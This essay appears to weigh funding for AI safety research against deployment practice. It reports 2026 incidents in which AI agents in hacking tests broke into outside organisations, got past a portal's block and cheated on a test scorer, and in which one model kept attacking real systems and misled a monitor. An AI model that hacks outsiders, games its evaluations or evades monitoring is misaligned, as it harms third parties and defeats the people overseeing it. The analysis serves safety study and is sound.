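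For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks, because they would have hidden what the models could do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that other protections were missing too. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It already used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's AI coding work, but not on these tests. There seems to be no scientific reason for leaving them out, since a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't lower a model's score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

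Anthropic's mistake was simpler, and resembled the earlier example of a practice network left connected to the internet. The company had hired an outside firm, Irregular, to build some of its hacking tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that neither company knew this while the tests were running. Checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests live would have helped to reveal the error. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations, and a later search found a fourth incident.

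In the Australian case, the agent was meant to be online. OpenAI had asked it to research public medical spending as part of an internal test. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and apparently nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time. The portal was also dated, so its owner's security practices contributed too.

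The known damage was limited. OpenAI's agents obtained some private data and code from Hugging Face. In Anthropic's most serious case, by its own account, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. In another Anthropic case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The Australian agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. The incidents show that poor operating practice can expose outsiders to harm, but they are weak evidence that it already causes much of the harm from AI. They are more useful as a warning of what a more capable or more hostile model could do under similar arrangements.

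An AI company's safety practices can also fail without any model misbehaving. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company did not run these filters on 133 million conversations with its contractors over the eleven months ending in April 2026. Research on better filters wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic wasn't applying the ones it already had to those conversations.

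### Detection and notification

The companies took between a week and several months to discover what their models had done.

| Incident (all dates 2026) | When it happened | When the company identified it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | By September |
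| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

OpenAI was less alert than the Hugging Face dates suggest, because it had received several warnings. In late May, a team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents and going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

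The people leading the response in early July did not understand that the agents were working together, although colleagues had seen signs of it six weeks earlier. A clear rule about whom to tell might have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own and announced it four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were involved.

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, but it stopped its hacking tests on the first day of its review and had identified three incidents by the second. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth case supports his view, because Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed it, and staff found the relevant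 records only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar search of old records, then took another four weeks to report it. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to establish more facts first. He accepted that it should have given notice much sooner, even with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

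When OpenAI gave notice, it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency running the portal opened the message a day and a half later, according to documents released on 23 November and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard on the ninth day. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The government is considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome.

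### Two causes in each incident

In all three cases, a model did something its operator didn't intend, and the way the operator had deployed it let this affect outsiders. Technical research addresses the first problem and deployment practice the second. Better work on either would probably have prevented most of the harm, so both critics and defenders of research spending can cite these incidents.

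The evidence suggests that training contributed to the behaviour of OpenAI's model. OpenAI found that the model cheated increasingly often during one training run, and that the training sometimes rewarded the cheating. The test made the problem worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A model that had learned to stop and report an impossible task would probably have looked for answers elsewhere much less often.

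METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour separately, and a research grant helped make Redwood's work possible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared messages and 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some agents adopted one another's goals, which partly fits Redwood's warning about motivations spreading during use. But the goal was to pass a test, and the habit of cheating had grown during training, so a better check before the test might have found it.

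OpenAI's experiments also provide the strongest evidence that deployment practice matters. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure during this kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. If this result holds outside the experiment, a company can make a badly behaved model far less dangerous without retraining it.

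In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and were reckless about harm. Its audits before release had found no sign of anything this severe.

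If Anthropic had kept to its first explanation, it might have repaired the network and learned much less about the model. It still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It can't identify a single root cause in training for the model's biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the test, newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Closing the connection was a complete fix for those tests and could have been done from the start, while research has not yet produced a complete fix for the model's behaviour.

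That comparison favours spending on practice, but only if operators can isolate the model. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Isolation wouldn't have worked for the Medicare agent, because it needed the internet to do its job, as most useful agents will. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 records, the monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the environment as simulated. Operators who rely on monitors will need research into making monitors harder to mislead.

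Outsiders have checked the claims about the models more thoroughly than the claims about operations. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its handling of the incident. CrowdStrike and other security advisers helped validate OpenAI's account, but OpenAI had hired them. Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to staff and records. An earlier outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The companies' claims that their normal safeguards would have stopped the attacks deserve some caution, since such claims reassure customers. Their admissions about missed warnings and open connections are easier to believe because they are embarrassing.

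These incidents are also not a representative sample. METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. It wants companies to log such cases systematically and, for the worst ones, investigate how both training and the conditions of use produced the behaviour. Until companies do this, nobody can say how often better practice alone would have prevented them.

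### What the companies spent in response

OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August. OpenAI described the cost as significant but gave no figure. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a similar rule had covered the alert of 27 June, staff might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

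In October, OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search old records for other incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations. At $500,000 a day, a year of incident response would cost over $180 million, about half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. OpenAI also increased its research effort, and Kwon told the inquiry that alignment work now took a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total computing power. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's six per cent for safety, which is a share of research and development computing only.

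Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and, for several weeks, the training exercises it considered riskiest. The testers must now keep tests offline by default, confirm before each test that it is offline, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it live. They should also check that every task can be solved. These rules are a small burden compared with a halted training run, though each test will take longer to prepare.

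Anthropic's largest transfer of staff began in April, before the company knew about any of the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped work on most new features. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards. Anthropic was worried that well-resourced attackers would target its newest model and that its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. Most teams had met the effort's goals by early summer.

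Anthropic put a large amount of skilled labour into deployment practice without a public scandal forcing it to, though it also had a commercial interest in protecting its models from theft. That work did not cover the tests run by outside firms, where all four incidents occurred. Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of most test records, after the tests had finished.

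## Competition and the use companies make of safety research

Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work helped to protect its own models from theft, while the tests it watched less closely endangered other organisations. This difference in attention may have been an oversight, but it is what one would expect if companies pay for safety mainly when an accident would harm them. The critics' third premise, that companies won't do enough of this work unprompted, depends on companies commonly behaving this way.

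### What a company gains from safety

Companies have a clear reason to prevent harm that their customers notice. If an AI assistant invents court cases, a law firm using it will probably catch the error and switch to another product. The threat of lawsuits, such as those that Character Technologies and Google settled, gives companies a reason to prevent some other harms.

Both incentives weaken when customers like what harms them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies more highly, so a company that removed the flattery might lose users to one that kept it. The incentives also weaken when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. The owner of a hacked server can't punish an AI company by cancelling a subscription, and can sue only after noticing the break-in and finding out who was responsible.

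In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, Krueger (2023) described protection from human extinction as a common good. Everyone benefits from it, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. He imagined making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or one for every $125,000 earned. The owners of a company that took this risk would bear only a tiny share of it, and they could not be held liable for extinction because no courts would remain. Ten thousand such systems would together carry about a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

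Some precautions will also put companies at a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. Krueger's example is keeping people in charge of decisions. Colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, whereas an AI system could act on it in milliseconds. A company that waits for its staff would fall far behind one that doesn't.

The third premise is true of some harms and false of others. Companies will probably do a fair amount to prevent invented facts, but too little to prevent harm to strangers or to users who enjoy the product. The difference depends on who is harmed, not on whether the work is technical or practical. Some of the work that companies won't fund is technical, because a company has as little reason to pay for alignment research that mainly reduces a risk to everyone as for a safeguard that mainly protects strangers.

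### How safer products can cause more harm

Critics also claim that companies can cancel the benefit of safety research by the way they use it. Suppose a chatbot answers a million medical questions a day and gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of its answers, or 20,000 times a day. If researchers halve that rate and use stays the same, the number of dangerous answers falls to 10,000 a day. If the improvement persuades more people to trust the chatbot and use triples, the number rises to 30,000. Total harm is the harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, so halving the harm per use reduces the total only if use less than doubles. If research removes 90 per cent of the harm per use, use has to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit.

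This arithmetic is easy to misuse because only the growth that the research caused should count against it. If use would have tripled anyway, the chatbot would have given 60,000 dangerous answers a day without the research, and the research prevented half of them. The total also leaves out the good answers and what people would have relied on without the chatbot. Someone who would otherwise have followed worse advice from a stranger online is better off, even though their question adds to the count.

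Krueger called one version of the problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as it improves, it becomes useful enough to make money well before it becomes trustworthy. For example, if an agent that pays invoices got one payment in five wrong, only hobbyists would use it, for perhaps 100 payments a day, and it would make 20 mistakes. At one error in a hundred, businesses would adopt it, and a million payments a day would produce 10,000 mistakes. At one error in a million, even 100 million payments a day would produce only 100 mistakes.

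In this example, the research that made the agent good enough to sell increased the harm, and later research reduced it by almost as much. The harm is therefore greatest if research stops halfway. The ditch of danger is as much a reason to finish the research, or to keep unfinished systems off the market, as it is to spend less on research.

### A model of a race

In those examples, the company doesn't deliberately take more risk, but competition can push it to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how with a simple mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

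Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

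In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or choose complete safety if μ is at least en. If μ is below en, each team has a reason to undercut the others, even though all would be better off if everyone chose complete safety.

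Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. When μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

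In this model, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More surprisingly, more information does too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes large risks if the second team is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the large risks. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, because a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

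The result about information is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's proposal to let the public track the pace of AI development inside companies, because each company would also learn how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and agree to slow down, and an agreement could end the race.

The race model has no variable for safety research, but one is easy to add. If research halves the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the teams finish in the same order as they would if μ had doubled. A higher μ reduces the risk in all three information cases. With five teams at enmity 1 that don't know any team's capability, the risk falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The model therefore supports the claim that companies take too few precautions, but not the claim that competition cancels the benefit of research.

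It is also a very simplified race, in which there is one winner and nothing goes wrong before the finish. Real AI companies release a series of products, and customers, courts and regulators can respond to each one.

### When cheaper safety fails to reduce risk

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) asked in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI. Their model has two main variables, safety and performance. Each level of safety limits the performance a company can achieve, and the company can raise that limit by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer.

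Suppose a company accepts a 4 per cent chance of disaster, and researchers then find a way to get the same performance at 2 per cent. The company can keep performance the same and enjoy the lower risk, or it can build a more capable system, return to a 4 per cent risk and overtake its rivals. If the rivals do the same, all of them end up with better AI and as much danger as before. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app, calls this risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets also encourage people to take more chances, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit, whereas competition between AI companies could cancel all of it.

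Whether a breakthrough in safety research reduces risk depends on how far companies are from the highest performance they can practically reach. Reckless companies are already at that limit, so a breakthrough can't make them go faster and instead makes them safer, just as better brakes help a driver who is already at top speed. More careful companies hold back for safety's sake, and a small breakthrough lets them hold back less. Small improvements may therefore achieve nothing until safety becomes so easy to achieve that these companies also reach the limit. After that, each further improvement reduces the risk.

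Cheaper safety can even increase total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and one particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself raises the limit on performance, in which case reckless companies would also offset some of the benefit.

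*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a related model, in which competitors divide a budget between safety and performance, to study how the price of computing power changes what they spend on safety. In this model, policy could influence the race through the price of computing, separately from any discovery about safety.

The race model and the trade-off model reach different conclusions about cheaper safety because they make different assumptions about what companies can do with it, and neither uses data on real companies to show which assumptions are right. Companies could cancel out the whole safety gain by taking more risk, but nobody has shown that they usually do. Risk compensation is a stronger reason to fund work on market behaviour than to favour deployment practice over technical research. Liability rules or agreements between companies can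 stop a company from turning extra safety into extra speed, whereas better monitoring, like better alignment, could make a company comfortable giving its agents riskier jobs.

Recent conduct shows a mix of racing and caution. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, but after the Hugging Face break-in it held back its largest planned training run, even though its rivals were free to carry on. A public accident can evidently outweigh competitive pressure for a while, but an incentive to be cautious before an accident happens would be much better.

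### The dispute over human feedback

Some safety researchers argue that no area of technical research is safe in itself. An AI system that reliably follows instructions will also follow an instruction to help build a more dangerous system. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. Above all, companies can immediately use a method for making AI do what people want, both in their products and in their engineers' tools. A researcher or donor therefore has to consider who will receive an idea and what they are likely to do with it.

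Few safety researchers think their work is certain to help. Most think it helps on balance, and examples of how companies might misuse it don't refute that view, though the concern seems valid. Interpretability research, for example, could speed up AI development while also steering companies toward models that people can inspect. Faster progress also isn't always more dangerous. If computer chips pile up while AI research stands still, a later breakthrough could have much more sudden effects.

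The best test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers have to build a basic solution before they can find out where it fails, and that more ambitious ways of supervising AI depend on the same techniques. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

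In the comments, a critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older model that had attracted far less attention. The critic believed that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Christiano attributed this popularity more to the free, simple chat window, and to the public not having realised how good language models already were, than to RLHF.

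The disagreement about money was smaller than it looked. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed it would bring forward artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, by a week or two. The critic still thought the effect was larger, because this money was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment.

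Neither side had a clean comparison of models with and without RLHF. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT and said that the later one, which used full RLHF, was a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI had trained the earlier one on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so both had learned from human feedback, and their other training data may also have differed. The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile replies made it hard to sell. The critic took this to show how a chatbot turns out without RLHF, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

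Christiano also expected companies to develop RLHF eventually without him. If so, he and his colleagues deserve less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making it safer. He answered that doing something sooner still matters, which applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

RLHF probably made models both safer and easier to sell, largely for the same reason, since customers want a chatbot that does what they ask and doesn't insult them. Donors can expect companies to pay for this kind of research themselves, as they evidently did in the years that Delaney and colleagues counted. The risk that a company will use safety research to make its products more competitive is greatest in the areas of research that least need donors' money.

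### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also gain a reputation for safety without doing any extra safety work if the usual safety tests reward ordinary technical progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how often they do. It combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, 0 no relationship, and −100 per cent exactly opposite rankings. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

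| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −31% |
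| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the benchmarks in the first four rows behaved much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They criticised Google DeepMind, for instance, for reporting a bias test as a safety measure when the test correlated with capability at 77 per cent.

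The "half" depends on which tests one counts as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a hard science exam, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors. A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths will mislead fewer patients. But the property will probably improve as companies build more capable models, so a donor's money would do more good elsewhere. Flattery became worse in the more capable models, so it is a better candidate for funding.

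Ren and colleagues suspect that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants. If so, some of the money that surveys record as technical safety funding pays for neither technical safety research nor deployment practice, the two kinds of work that critics compare. Ren and colleagues didn't estimate how much.

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and later tests gave different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of AI agents' tendency to behave unsafely, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10 per cent on the scale above) between a model's safety and its position on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had counted an earlier version of that leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, which shows how unsettled the categories are.

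*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is safe. Accuracy averaged across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The same benchmark can therefore look like a capability test or an independent safety test, depending on which number a company reports. The benchmark's official score is more seriously flawed, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

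The benchmarks also ranked the models very differently. Of 18 models that completed three of the tests, a small Llama model from Meta was the least likely to carry out harmful tasks, but it classified only 4 per cent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, and their results show that small samples can mislead. They found an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared across 18.

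A larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Across 56 benchmarks, tests of the same capability ranked models fairly consistently, but tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other.

In 2024, many safety scores repeated what capability scores already showed. By 2026, a problem at least as serious was that safety benchmarks with the same label could give conflicting results. A company can report accurate results from only the benchmarks on which its model does best. Customers who can't tell which model is safer can't reward the company that made it, so even the commercial incentive to prevent harm to customers is weaker than it looks.

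## The case for putting technical research first

If customers can't tell which model is safer, their purchases can't determine which safety work gets funded, so someone else has to decide. Many donors and researchers think technical research should come first. An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone kill millions of people, could do more harm than all of today's chatbots combined. Customers, courts and regulators already press companies to fix their products, while hardly anyone will pay to solve a problem that hasn't appeared yet. Once researchers publish a solution, every company can use it. Research also takes years, so it can't be left until after a disaster.

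### Severity

In May 2023, leaders of the AI industry signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Funders who accept this reasoning feel obliged to act on it. Coefficient Giving (2026) says it would hold itself responsible for a global catastrophe from AI or biotechnology that its funding could have prevented.

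Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is avoiding extinction from AI really an urgent priority?*, rejected this ranking. They thought a global priority had to be urgent as well as important, and that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They expected people to cause disasters with AI well before any system went rogue. They argued that the signatories should have been shutting down their data centres if they believed current systems might kill everyone, and should have given more weight to harm that was already happening if they thought the danger depended on a future scientific advance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also put more urgent harms first, especially when researchers are short of resources.

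The argument from urgency now looks weak. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered. They came nowhere near threatening humanity, but their operator had lost control of them, and researchers no longer need a scientific breakthrough to study the problem. The warning about human misuse is more convincing, but it doesn't count against the severity claim, because people who worry about catastrophe usually include mass-casualty misuse.

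Some critics complained in 2023 that talk of extinction distracted the public from present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* collects many of these complaints and argues that they are probably wrong. Even if they are wrong, money differs from attention because a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

A more serious difficulty is that severity, though a good reason to put catastrophic harm before everyday harm, is not by itself a reason to put technical work before practical work. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, accepts that artificial superintelligence could be catastrophic, but he thinks the basic danger is the power it would give people rather than the chance that it would go rogue. If he is right, a perfectly obedient system could still help its user destroy a city, and controlling who may use it would matter at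 least as much as alignment.

Lazar made a related objection in *Science* in 2023 with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which considers a model's risks together with the people and institutions around it. The dispute is about method as well as which harms are worst. Lazar did not want less technical research, and Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that he called for deep technical work combined with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

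At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT explained how one technical result can apply to both remote and present harms. Suppose an AI system maximises a measure that leaves out some of what its user cares about. He and Simon Zhuang proved that, under mild assumptions, the system will eventually make the user's situation arbitrarily bad, because it sacrifices whatever the measure omits. Safety researchers usually read this as a warning about powerful AI. But if the measure omits the interests of particular people, such as a minority ignored by a recommendation system, the proof implies the system will leave those people worse off, not just fail to help them. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another, which may not be true of real systems.

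### Pressure from customers, courts and regulators

The claim about neglect holds only if outside pressure works reasonably well on products. *Why AI safety should be for profit* attributes companies' safety efforts to lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff, rather than to ethics. It compares AI with cybersecurity, where a large industry grew up once break-ins became expensive. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users also suggests that pressure can work.

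That update was so sycophantic that users complained. Judging by the experiments of Cheng, De Freitas and their colleagues, users are unlikely to press companies to remove milder flattery or the hints that keep them chatting with a companion app.

Courts and regulators can act where customers don't, but they act slowly, while millions of people keep using the products. A court needs a victim who can identify the harm and its cause. The Garcia case took 15 months to reach a settlement that did not establish the cause, and the Federal Trade Commission began by asking companies questions.

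Customers may do more for alignment than for product design. One contributor to a safety forum expects the largest future revenues to come from agents sold to businesses, which care a great deal whether an agent secretly works against them and not at all whether it is engaging. Participants in *ceselder's Shortform*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, point to flirtatious AI characters and the return of flattery in ChatGPT. Both descriptions are plausible, since a company that buys an agent to pay invoices will demand reliability, while a lonely person may pay for a companion that flatters them. The market would then supply a good deal of alignment and neglect consumer product design, but the defence depends on the reverse.

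The case for putting technical research first is much stronger for rare failures. Critch, an AI researcher whose ranking of research areas appears below, imagined a million uses of an AI system, any of which could end in disaster. For even a 55 per cent chance that none would, each use must be about 99.99994 per cent safe. Most customers would be delighted with a system that failed once in 100,000 uses, although it would fail about ten times in a million. That hardly matters if each failure is a mistyped invoice, but if one could start an epidemic, customers' experience is no guide to safety, because nobody notices the problem until it is too late.

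Work on future problems once had no funders, but Coefficient Giving and the AI companies now spend large sums on it. That may still be too little given the danger, but product design has no comparable funder.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

Some technical work needs no donor because companies can't sell their products without it. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten research areas on how much they would help to prevent extinction or something equally bad. He also scored how neglected each area was and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. All scores are out of ten, and Critch called them entirely subjective.

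| Research area | Aim | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Teach AI what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train AI systems that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
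| Side-effect minimisation | Limit the damage AI does while pursuing a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Make AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for AI's effects | 8 | 7 | 5 |

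Critch gave robustness a low score partly because companies need robust systems before they can launch products. Preference learning covers much of what people now call alignment, including training on human ratings. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers "just well enough" to sell them products and advertisements. He also thought progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on treaties. This is a version of the argument that companies cancel out the benefit of safety research.

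Critch's forecasts look reasonable so far, since Delaney and colleagues counted company papers and found that human feedback and interpretability were the largest categories. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* suggests that interpretability might attract private money because a company that sells interpretability tools earns more if the tools' output is truthful and useful. Critch expected something similar, but warned that he might lose enthusiasm for the field if all its work became commercial or military.

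A safety researcher who reviewed the ranking agreed that companies had strong incentives to make AI do what people want. Mainly for that reason, the reviewer had put the risk of an existentially bad failure at only 10 per cent if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened. The reviewer was also more optimistic than Critch about how well ordinary governance would cope. But a 10 per cent risk is still enormous, so a donor who accepts Critch's view of incentives could reasonably keep funding alignment.

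Critch's ranking supports moving money within technical research, away from methods that improve products and toward those that help society hold companies to account. It doesn't support moving money to deployment practice, since all ten areas are research. A donor who followed it in 2020 would have left human feedback to OpenAI and funded work on accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* also covers which problems industry will solve on its own. It is an interview about a longer work that he wrote with David Krueger.

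### Methods that every company can use

Redesigning how one companion app says goodbye helps only that app's users, whereas any company can adopt a published training method. Companies sometimes fund shared research for this reason. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund gave 11 organisations more than $5 million in total. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch agents that are scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. Every company that runs agents could use a good monitor.

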